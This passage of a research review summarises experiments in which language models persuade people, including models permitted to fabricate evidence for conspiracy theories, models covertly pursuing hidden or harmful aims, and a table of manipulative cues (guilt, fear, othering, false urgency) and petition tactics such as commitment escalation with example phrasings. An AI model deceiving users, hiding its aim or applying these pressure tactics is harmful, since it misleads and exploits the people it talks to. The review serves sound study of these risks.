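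Models made false statements in 94 percent of conversations when they argued for a false answer and in only 7 percent when they argued for a true one, even though they had the same permission to lie in both cases. Human and model persuaders together relied on paltering alone, using misleading statements but no false ones, in just 51 of 3,563 conversations, although coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Persuaders who are free to lie seem to have little reason to limit themselves to misleading truths.

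Even with permission to lie, models conceded in 8 percent of conversations where they argued for a false answer, compared with only one of 1,467 where they argued for a true one. Nearly half of the concessions came from a single question, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The correct answer is day nine, and models that had to argue for day five conceded 54 percent of the time. Inventing a document that nobody can check is much easier than getting around arithmetic that the listener can do. When conversations that ended in a concession were excluded, the overall advantage for true answers shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance, so the concessions may explain part of that advantage.

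### When lying pays

These results mostly fit the idea that lying helps a persuader most when the true evidence is against them. Permission to lie did not measurably increase persuasion when a model argued about ordinary British policies. In the conspiracy experiments, the promoting model lost about 7 points without that permission, while the debunking model lost about 2, a loss small enough to be chance. The debunking model could do without false claims because the real evidence was on its side. When lying was allowed, true and false positions were about equally persuasive among people who could not tell them apart.

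One finding that fits less well is that GPT-4o did not rely mainly on lies when it promoted conspiracy theories. In the January version, its claims had an average accuracy score of 70 in the first experiment and 77 in the second, and only about 20 percent of those in the first scored below 40. If true and false claims moved belief equally, removing that fifth should have reduced the effect by about a fifth. Yet requiring accuracy reduced it by about a third, even in conversations where the model complied.

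Perhaps a few false claims produced much of the persuasive effect. For instance, scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which makes secret spraying imaginable but doesn't show that it happens. An invented classified document seems to show that it does, and the true claims around it make the document more believable. If so, the number of true facts available to a persuader matters less than whether any of them bear directly on the conclusion, and a persuader with dozens of accurate background facts can still gain a lot from one lie.

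The prompt may also have changed more than the accuracy of individual claims. It also told the model to aim for logical accuracy, which could have made it hedge, mention counterevidence or avoid the insinuations that make paltering work. Researchers could test this by replacing only the false claims in the same conversations with true ones, but nobody has done so.

Most of the claims GPT-4o made for conspiracy theories were accurate, but this does not hold for every model. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave newer models permission to invent evidence, and between 82 and 89 percent of the claims that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 made for conspiracy theories were false. How much a model lies therefore depends on the model as well as on the evidence available.

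The quiz experiments can't measure how much lying adds to persuasion, because they had no condition in which the persuader had to be honest. Most conspiracy theories have some true facts that seem to support them, but there is almost no true evidence that Munch painted *The Ballet of the Swan*. A model restricted to accurate claims should therefore lose nearly all of its ability to persuade people of wrong trivia answers, a much larger loss than GPT-4o showed with conspiracy theories.

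### Correction and refusal

The beliefs that models induced were easy to reverse, at least straight away. After the promoting conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a new conversation. In the January version, this lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second experiment, they ended 3.2 points below.

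Conditions for correction were unusually good. The correcting model had the full transcript, people heard the rebuttal within minutes, and the researchers told them that they had probably heard false claims. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets none of this help. The correcting model's task was also to find and rebut false claims, so it would have fewer claims to rebut when a model has misled someone with true statements.

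The fourth experiment also measured what people would say in public. Participants wrote a social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers combined the post's stance with that likelihood, so a post its writer would never share did not count, however strongly worded. Promotion and debunking had asymmetric effects on this measure. So even when they change private belief by similar amounts, as in the first two experiments, they may not have similar effects on public debate.

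Developers can also train a model to refuse. GPT-5.2, one of the four models in the fourth experiment, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory, although its prompt allowed it to make things up, as GPT-4o had readily done. But OpenAI's newer models don't refuse every request to mislead people. GPT-5, which is slightly older, made false statements in 96 percent of the conversations in which Jones and colleagues told it to defend a wrong answer. Their prompt explained that participants had consented to temporary deception, and a physics puzzle is less sensitive than a conspiracy theory, so either difference might explain why GPT-5 complied. GPT-5.2 also debunked conspiracy theories effectively in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, so a model can refuse to promote them and still argue well against them.

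## Emotional pressure, social pressure and a hidden aim

The experiments that stopped models from using facts compared evidence only with gentle rhetoric, and moral reframing and deep canvassing are gentle too. None of these experiments show how well a model persuades by frightening people, making them feel guilty or turning them against others. They also don't show whether a model is more persuasive when it hides its aim.

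### Adding pressure to an argument

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested harsher tactics in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued about a public policy, how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or which of two invented food supplements to choose. People rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of at least five turns with the model.

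The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first talked to a model that the researchers had told to pursue a covert goal with specific manipulative cues (the cue model). The second talked to a model that also had a covert goal (the covert-goal model), but the researchers did not tell it to use cues and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of having a conversation.

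The researchers chose eight cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples below all come from an invented conversation about whether police should use live facial recognition, one of the policies in the experiments.

| Cue | What the model does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel that they are doing wrong, if only by not acting | "If you stay silent, the next victim is partly your fault." |
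| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one | "Without this, no child in your town is safe." |
| Othering and maligning | Gives another group bad traits or blames it unfairly | "Only people with something to hide are against it." |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in other people, the media or institutions | "The newspapers will never tell you the truth about this." |
| Doubt in one's perception | Makes the person distrust their own judgement or memory | "I think you're misremembering what you read." |
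| False promise | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to come | "Sign, and burglary on your street will stop." |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses the person to fit in with a group | "Everyone else on your street already supports it." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or a shortage | "This is your last chance to be heard." |

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the cue model's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 percent of the covert-goal model's. The most common cues were fear, maligning and guilt. A language model counted the cues. It was right about 95 percent of the time on a test set of clear examples, but only 57 percent on a set chosen to be difficult. Random errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the difference between the models is probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain.

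Akbulut and colleagues measured two kinds of belief change. A belief counted as strengthened if the person started neutral or on the persuader's side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the persuader's end of the scale. It counted as reversed if the person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| Domain | Change in belief | Cue model (%) | Covert-goal model (%) | Cards (%) |
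|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Policy | Reversed | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Finance | Strengthened | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Finance | Reversed | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Health | Strengthened | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Health | Reversed | 55 | 41 | 46 |

On policy, the difference between the two models could be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the cues had no effect. For reversed beliefs, a rough calculation gives an interval of about −3 to 10 percentage points for the cue model's advantage, so the cues could have added a fair amount without the experiment detecting it.

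In finance, the cue model strengthened more beliefs than the covert-goal model, a statistically significant difference of 7 percentage points. The covert-goal model was 25 points ahead of the cards, so most of the gain came from talking to a persuasive model at all. The two models were about equally successful at reversing beliefs in finance.

The cue model's advantage was largest in health, where it reversed 14 percentage points more beliefs than the covert-goal model and also strengthened more, but it is doubtful that the cues were the reason. The covert-goal model did unusually badly here and strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. People rated how knowledgeable it was at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the cue model. Both scored above 4.3 in the policy conversations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the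 information in its instructions, which made the conversations dull. The instruction to use cues may have made it stick less closely to that information, in which case people were responding to a livelier conversation as well as to any pressure.

The researchers had checked their automated cue counter only on policy conversations, so they did not count cues in the finance and health conversations. They therefore confirmed that the cue model used more cues only in policy, where the two models were about equally persuasive. The models did not differ detectably in any domain in how many people went on to act, for example by signing a petition or investing a bonus.

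The published comparisons between countries combine all three groups, so they don't show whether the cues worked better in one country than in another. People in India did respond differently from people in the United Kingdom and the United States on most measures.

### More manipulation against less

The covert-goal model was not fully honest, so these results don't compare manipulation with honesty. Like the cue model, the covert-goal model hid its goal, whereas Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as open about its goals. It also used a cue in about one reply in eleven without being told to.

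A model given a goal seems to use some pressure without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk with simulated users, this time including a version meant only to help the user reach a decision. Cues appeared in 1.9 percent of that version's replies, compared with 22.3 percent for the covert-goal model and 64.5 percent for the cue model. Simulated users are not people, however, and all the persuading models used more cues with them than with real participants.

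The experiment therefore compares more manipulation with less. It can't show how either model would have compared with one that stated its aim and used no cues. The two models may also have differed in truthfulness, since the researchers describe a ban on deception only for the covert-goal model. If the cue model made up more claims, those may explain some of its advantage.

A smaller experiment had a similar result on whether models need instruction in manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people discuss hypothetical purchases or emotional dilemmas with GPT-4o. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Two versions of the model had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and one of these also had a list of established psychological tactics.

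The list gave no detectable advantage. People switched to a harmful option in 59.6 percent of purchase decisions with the version that had the list, and in 61.4 percent with the version that had only the goal. (The abstract gives 62.3 percent for the second figure, which doesn't change the conclusion.) For emotional dilemmas, the figures were 41.5 and 42.3 percent. But with 233 people in six groups, the researchers could have missed an increase of around ten percentage points from the list.

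Even the version without the list was instructed to consider the person's emotions and the weaknesses that went with their personality before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal about how to manipulate people, so a list of tactics would add little. The list may also have made the model's hidden aim easier to notice. In the purchase conversations, 28.9 percent of people who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent for the version without it, although these percentages represent only a handful of people.

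### Which cues went with success

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether conversations with a particular cue were more likely to end in a change of belief or an action. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end this way, while those in which the model maligned other groups or sowed doubt about the person's environment were more likely to.

The researchers randomised only the instructions, not the individual cues, and a model chooses its words in response to what the other person writes. The study therefore does not establish that fear and guilt backfire while maligning others works. That may still be true, since people often resent attempts to make them feel guilty.

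Suppose Daniel tells the model in his first message that he will never accept facial recognition in public places. The model tries two ordinary arguments, neither of which persuades him, and then says that crime victims are counting on him. Daniel still doesn't change his mind. The conversation is recorded as a failure of guilt, but the model appealed to guilt because Daniel was already hard to persuade. Maligning might look effective for the opposite reason. Someone who complains about corrupt politicians invites the model to agree, and may already be inclined to support a policy that politicians oppose.

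The topic could also create such patterns. Crime is easier to make frightening than railways, so if people have firmer opinions about crime, appeals to fear will seem less persuasive than they are. The correlations are also exploratory. The researchers tested many combinations of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the findings are likely due to chance. They also had to revise the results after discovering an error in how they had filtered the data.

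To measure a cue's effect, researchers would have to assign it at random. For example, they could stop the model at a fixed point in each conversation and add a sentence that appeals to guilt for a random half of the participants and a neutral sentence of the same length for the rest. Akbulut and colleagues did not assign cues at random, so their results can't support a ranking of the eight cues by effectiveness.

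### A friendly tone

Models that can choose their tactics tend to use pleasant ones. The version of GPT-4o given a list of tactics relied most on making options sound enjoyable, and it used guilt in only 5 percent of its replies about emotional dilemmas and 2 percent of its replies about purchases. Warmth is less obviously manipulative than guilt, but it can also make a claim more convincing without giving any reason to believe it.

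*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one of a set of sample questions and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational.

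The researchers think this happens because a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. McVerry does not give the size of the effect, and credibility ratings don't measure changes of opinion, so the result can't be compared with the persuasive effects in other experiments. Since all of the answers were false, the experiment also can't show whether a friendly tone helps falsehoods more than truths, though it presumably helps both.

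This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which belief fell just as much when the model made much less effort to build rapport. But those participants were given plenty of specific evidence, whereas Liao and Sundar's participants asked one question from a list and got one answer, with little to judge it by. Style may matter mostly when people have no better way to decide whether something is true.

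Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage people to check the answer. A small warning icon did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to see whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half clicked it when they had the choice. Some may have done so because they were already suspicious, so the button may protect other people less.

### Hiding the aim

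Hiding an aim is a tactic in its own right. People who know that a salesperson earns a commission can discount the advice or check it elsewhere. Hiding the commission deprives them of that defence, even if the advice is entirely true. In principle, a persuader should do better when its aim is hidden.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied hidden aims in everyday advice. In their experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom chose a practical question, for example about money, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some people talked to a neutral assistant. The others talked to one that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as depending on the chatbot when lonely, or something beneficial, such as seeking support from other people. At each turn, the steering assistants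 could use one of three randomly chosen tactics, such as flattery, invented scarcity or an appeal to authority.

| Assistant | Change in belief towards its aim, without personal information (points) | With personal information (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden harmful aim | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Hidden beneficial aim | −2.8 | −0.4 |

The changes in the second row are too small to distinguish from zero. People who talked to a neutral assistant shifted their belief by 1.4 points on average. Giving the assistants information about each user's personality, values and circumstances made no detectable difference, as in several earlier experiments.

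Harmful aims were clearly more successful than beneficial ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the beneficial aims left little to change. Most people already agree that a lonely person should talk to friends, so an assistant with the hidden aim of convincing them of this can barely change their views. The result therefore doesn't mean that people prefer bad advice.

The assistants with beneficial aims hid them just as carefully as those with harmful aims and chose from the same tactics, but they had no measurable effect. Secrecy and psychological tactics are evidently not enough to change people's opinions when there is little room for change. How much they add when there is room is unknown, because no assistant pursued a harmful aim openly.

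### Eight weeks of covert argument

The largest experiment on concealment appears to show that it fails. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

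The researchers asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes. Eight weeks of covert argument moved 1 percent of people to the side the chatbot argued for, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved 21 percent. The researchers also report the average change in opinion on a five-point scale. Converted to a 0 to 100 scale, the persuasive effect was about 1 point for covert argument and 12 points for the open conversation. The 12-point effect is close to what other experiments have found for conversations with persuasive models.

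Openness was only one of many differences between the two treatments.

| | Covert argument | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Only when an everyday conversation offered an opening | One conversation set up for the purpose |
| People who encountered the topic | 60 percent | Everyone who had the conversation |
| Place of basic income in the conversation | A passing remark | The whole subject |
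| Words in sentences that named it (median per conversation) | 54 | 212 |
| Time before the researchers measured opinion | Up to eight weeks | None |

The chatbot's instructions allowed only one or two sentences of argument per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally. Someone who asked for help with a budget might first read that a basic income would make such planning easier, and then get the help. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page to create more openings, but 40 percent still never saw basic income mentioned.

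We can roughly estimate how much of the gap these differences explain. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions normally vary between people, and the open effect was 0.36. If the covert effect came entirely from people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, it was 0.068 for them. The corresponding estimate for people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey is 0.14. By that last estimate, the open conversation was still about two and a half times as effective, and it contained about four times as many words on the subject.

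So secrecy may not have weakened the covert argument at all. This calculation is rough, because Velez and colleagues chose the one-day window after seeing the data, and people who had an opening that day may differ from the rest. With a seven-day window, the estimate falls to 0.087. Still, the calculation shows that the tenfold difference can't be used to measure how much secrecy weakens an argument.

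Repeating the covert argument did not seem to help either. The third of people whose conversations had offered the most openings for it before the covert phase later had 1.9 persuasive conversations each on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. Perhaps one more passing remark adds almost nothing, but both averages are so low that we can infer little about the effect of twenty remarks.

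### What a persuader gives up by hiding

Even if secrecy does no harm by itself, hiding an aim restricts what a persuader can say. A chatbot that made twenty claims about basic income to someone planning a holiday would immediately reveal its aim. The covert chatbot therefore could not hold a long conversation full of relevant claims, which is what best predicts persuasion in other experiments.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it. The researchers had warned all participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

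By contrast, people easily recognised the open attempt. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade me" than the control group rated the chat about autumn, but still changed their minds. This fits *Just the Facts*, in which disclosing the model's aim made no clear difference. Recognising a persuader's aim appears to offer only modest protection against a well-argued case.

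Hiding an aim weakens persuasion much less when the person has brought up the subject. Velez and colleagues have some evidence for this from the weeks before the main experiment, when they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They told the chatbot either to present social media positively or to give a balanced account. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of covert argument on basic income. The assistants with hidden harmful aims in the experiment by Shen and colleagues had the same advantage, because people had come to them for advice on the subject.

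A shopping assistant can often conceal its aim while persuading with accurate evidence. When a customer asks which fitness tracker to buy, the assistant can make many accurate claims about the one that earns its owner the highest commission, without mentioning the commission. To measure what the concealment adds, researchers would need to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them about the commission. *Just the Facts* ran a version of this test, but the aim it disclosed was to correct a false belief, and people may react differently when the aim is to make money from them.

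## Actions and lasting change: where facts about the issue do less

Campaigns and companies usually want people to do something, such as sign, give, buy or vote, but most experiments on persuasion by models measure only opinions. When researchers also measured actions, models changed those too. Supplying facts about the issue was the best approach for changing opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight approaches they compared. Helping people plan how to act worked about as well as pressure, so pressure was not clearly the best substitute.

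### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of several real petitions, for example to end the suffering of mother pigs, to let asylum seekers work or to oppose facial recognition. Each person then chatted for about seven minutes with a model that either tried to get them to sign or discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

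The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and five models. Some models were told to give information about the petition or the organisation, and others had one of 200 varied persuasion prompts. Signing was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group, or about 13 extra signatures for every 100 people. The share of an earned bonus that people gave to the organisation was also 4.9 percentage points higher. When they could redirect money to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation.

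The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants, eight strategy prompts and four models, two of them newer than those in the first. Signing rose by 19.7 points. Better strategies can't explain the whole increase over the first experiment, because the same prompt for information about the issue raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. The two newer models or the partly different set of petitions may have contributed.

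### Opinions and signatures

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations are very imprecise. A rough calculation gives intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Random error in each condition's estimate also pulls a correlation towards zero. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of a link, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

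There is stronger evidence that information affects opinions and actions differently. The amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on support (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second) but weakly and negatively with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the varied prompts, but both raised signing by about the same amount. In the second, the information prompt was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for signing.

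One reason may be that the two outcomes depend on different people. In exploratory analyses, the models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among those who did. Suppose Ruth already thinks farmers should not keep sows in narrow crates, but has never done anything about it. More facts will barely change her opinion, but a short conversation might get her to sign. The same facts might make her neighbour, who thinks the current rules are strict enough, less sure of his view, but he still won't sign. Political scientists call getting supporters like Ruth to act mobilisation, to distinguish it from persuasion.

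Opinions and actions can also diverge when a model argues for something false. In the conspiracy experiments, debunking a theory and promoting one both changed participants' private beliefs, but debunking had a large effect on their mock social-media posts and promoting had little (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). People may entertain a theory that they would be embarrassed to share. A mock post has no real consequences, though, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour than a signature on a real petition.

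### Eight ways to ask for a signature

Hackenburg and colleagues took the eight strategies in their second experiment from research on persuasion and political mobilisation. The examples in the table are invented and concern the petition about pigs.

| Strategy | What the model does | Invented example | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Uses any, all or none of the other seven | – | 23.7 |
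| Implementation intentions | Helps the person plan when, where and how to act | "When this chat ends, open the page and enter your name." | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Leads the person through small agreements to a pledge | "You agree that pigs can suffer. So would you back a ban? Would you sign for one?" | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Uses vivid images, empathy and a sense of injustice | "Imagine being unable to turn round for weeks." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
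| Identity labelling | Describes the person as someone who acts on their values | "You're clearly not someone who just talks." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Asks the person to imagine how they will feel if they do nothing | "How will you feel next year if nothing has changed?" | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Gives evidence that individual actions have measurable results | "A petition like this one changed the law in another country." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
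| Information about the issue | Gives facts, evidence and expert findings | "Vets have found more signs of stress in sows kept in crates." | 16.2 |

The table gives only a range for four strategies, inferred from their place in the ranking. The overall average implies that these four raised signing by about 19 points on average.

Commitment escalation is the clearest case of manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions. It exploits people's wish to be consistent. They readily agree to each small step, then feel that refusing at the end would contradict what they have said, although believing that pigs can suffer doesn't commit anyone to signing this particular petition. Identity labelling works in a similar way and adds flattery, since a five-minute conversation gives a model little basis for judging someone's character.

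Emotional activation and anticipated regret can be legitimate or manipulative. Sympathy for a suffering animal may be appropriate. But the researchers say emotional activation is meant to create a state "that compels action", which leaves little room for the person's own judgement. If the model exaggerates what a single signature could prevent, anticipated regret becomes an appeal to guilt, one of the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

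Both kinds of information are rational persuasion in content if the claims are true and relevant. Claims about impact are easier to abuse, because hardly anyone can check how much difference one more signature makes. Making a plan gives people no new reason to sign, but it helps those who already want to. It becomes manipulative if the model starts planning before the person has decided, like a salesperson who asks which delivery day would suit before the customer has agreed to buy. The combined strategy could be rational persuasion or manipulation, depending on what the model chose to do.

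All the persuading models had instructions to hide their aim, so none of them fully met Akbulut and colleagues' standard for rational persuasion, which requires openness about goals. The experiment therefore had no fully honest condition. Because the instructions applied to every strategy, they can't explain why some strategies did better than others.

The ranking doesn't show that manipulation produces more signatures than legitimate approaches. Planning and commitment escalation differed by only 0.6 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error for a difference between two strategies is roughly 4 points, so the two strategies in most pairs could be equally effective. Only the larger gaps are convincing, such as the 7.5 points between the combined strategy and information about the issue.

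The combined strategy may have done best because the model could choose an approach to suit each person, or because several approaches together work better than one. People who had talked to these models later gave high ratings for nearly all the psychological effects the strategies aim to produce, which fits either explanation. A similar mixed prompt came second to information in the 2025 experiments on opinions, so letting a model choose freely seems to work well for both outcomes.

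Information about the issue may also have done worst because a model that spends the conversation on farming practices has less time to talk about signing. Planning, commitment and impact, by contrast, all direct attention to signing. The researchers could test this by adding the same direct request to sign at the end of every conversation. If information about the issue then caught up, its weakness would have come from the missing request rather than the facts.

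Giving facts about the issue was no longer the most effective strategy, but it still raised signing by 16.2 points, about four fifths of the average for the other seven. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to have the conversations, and they suggest that getting people to have them at all may be the main obstacle to influencing behaviour this way. They also note that signing a petition is easy, so the results may not extend to harder decisions such as getting vaccinated.

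### Facts about what a donation achieves

The last experiment in the 2026 comparison of models with expert humans tested a different kind of information, concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They instructed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, to give such facts as its only strategy. After a text conversation with a canvasser or the model, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

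| Persuader | Increase in share of the £1 given, compared with control (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The model raised 14.7 points more than the canvassers, or about 15 pence more per person. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 points higher with the model, and those who gave donated 12.9 points more.

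A model whose instructions call only for facts can therefore change behaviour substantially, as long as the facts concern the act and its results. But the experiment compared a model with humans, not one strategy with another, so the model could have raised as much or more by using guilt. It may also have had the same advantages of speed and length that helped models win the contests over political opinions.

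It is also unclear whether the model kept to its instructions. Participants rated their conversation partner on seven psychological mechanisms, one for each individual strategy in the petition experiment. They rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven, including emotional activation and anticipated regret. The gap was largest for planning (15.0 points) and commitment escalation (12.6 points). Information about impact, the strategy the researchers had assigned, ranked third (10.3 points).

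The model may have started asking for commitments and helping people plan. If so, part of its success came from tactics that its prompt did not mention, some possibly manipulative. But these ratings measure what people felt, not what the model wrote. Someone who has just decided to give 80 pence may agree that the conversation moved them, taught them something and made them feel committed, whichever of these happened. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as a possible reason why all the ratings were higher.

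Such ratings have some value, because in the petition experiment people generally gave the highest scores to the mechanism that the assigned strategy was meant to activate. The order of the differences is harder to interpret, because experienced charity fundraisers presumably also talk about what a donation achieves. That would narrow the model's lead on that mechanism even if the model mainly talked about what a donation achieves. To find out what the model did, researchers would need to code the transcripts for each tactic without knowing how much each person gave.

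### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades within months, but some of it can last. The 2024 conspiracy study is unusual because its effect persisted for two months. In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinion again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. PsyPost reports a similar figure for the voter study by Lin and colleagues. Velez and colleagues also followed up their test of a chatbot that presented social media positively. The longest follow-up was in the comparison with expert humans, where participants answered the same questions again in September 2026.

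| Conversations | Time until follow-up | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British politics | 1 month | – | – | 36 to 42% |
| Models on election candidates | Weeks | – | – | About a third |
| Chatbot with a hidden slant on social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 standard deviations | 60% |
| Models on British politics, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
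| Human persuaders on British politics, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The models' remaining effect was 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so it had probably not vanished. The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and about two thirds of the participants in the political experiments answered it.

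The effect on people's opinions doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If it shrank by 60 percent every month, as the one-month figures suggest, about 1 percent would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. But 14 percent remained, which suggests that a small part of the change is fairly stable, although the figures come from different experiments and models.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision, and the model's lead had shrunk from 14.7 points to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. Some participants may have felt that they had already done their part, so this doesn't mean that people regretted their earlier donation.

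An act also doesn't need to be repeated to matter. A charity keeps a donation, and the organisation behind a petition keeps the signature and an email address it can use to ask for more. To get either, a persuader only needs to influence the person until they submit the form. An influence that fades quickly is much less useful for a vote several weeks away.

### Honest and manipulative tactics over time

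Nearly all of these figures describe models that relied on information or used a mixture of strategies, so they can't show whether the effects of manipulation fade faster than those of evidence. The one-month estimate for GPT-4o combines all eight strategy prompts, and every model in the long follow-up on political opinions had the information prompt. The slanted account of social media comes closest to a test of manipulation, but the 60 percent estimate is very uncertain. The interval for the later effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 standard deviations, so the effect might have almost disappeared or not faded at all. There was also no version in which the chatbot disclosed its slant.

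In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people model replies that either were worded neutrally or made manipulative appeals to authority, urgency, popularity or the common good, and checked for effects after a day and a week. After a week, their index of persistence was 0.61 for appeals to authority and 0.32 for neutral wording.

This is weak evidence that the effects of manipulation last. The index depends partly on a mathematical model from epidemiology, and it was 0.32 for neutral replies, so it doesn't measure only the effect of manipulation. Each person also saw several kinds of message, so a change in their general trust in AI a week later is hard to attribute to any one of them. Asif and colleagues also compared manipulative wording with neutral wording, not with a strong, evidence-based argument.

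Manipulation could produce either less or more lasting change than honest persuasion. The effects of pressure and flattery may fade sooner, since opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to. Lies may also lose their effect if people come across the truth over several months. But the corrections that reversed belief in the conspiracy experiments came within minutes, and most people who hear an invented statistic about railways will never see anyone refute it. They may also forget the statistic but keep the opinion they formed from it.

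No published experiment appears to have made any of these comparisons over weeks or months:

- a model that may lie against one that must be accurate, arguing for the same position
- a model that uses guilt, fear or other manipulative cues against one that uses only evidence
- a model that hides its aim against one that states it

Researchers could begin with data they already have. The month-long follow-up to the 2025 experiments included people who had talked with models told to use information and people who had talked with models told to tell moving stories. Comparing how much of each effect remained would take little work, although the groups may be too small for a clear answer. Organisations that run petitions could report how many signers later unsubscribed from their emails. If people who signed after commitment escalation unsubscribed sooner than those who signed after hearing what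 a signature achieves, that would suggest that the pressure had produced signatures from people who didn't much support the cause.

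## Why more persuasive models were less accurate

The fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the models' claims in the 2025 political experiments as accurate. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was higher. The information prompt, the most persuasive of the eight, reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it reduced the share from 70 to 56 percent in the second experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in the third.

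The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed in training, so the cause is unknown.

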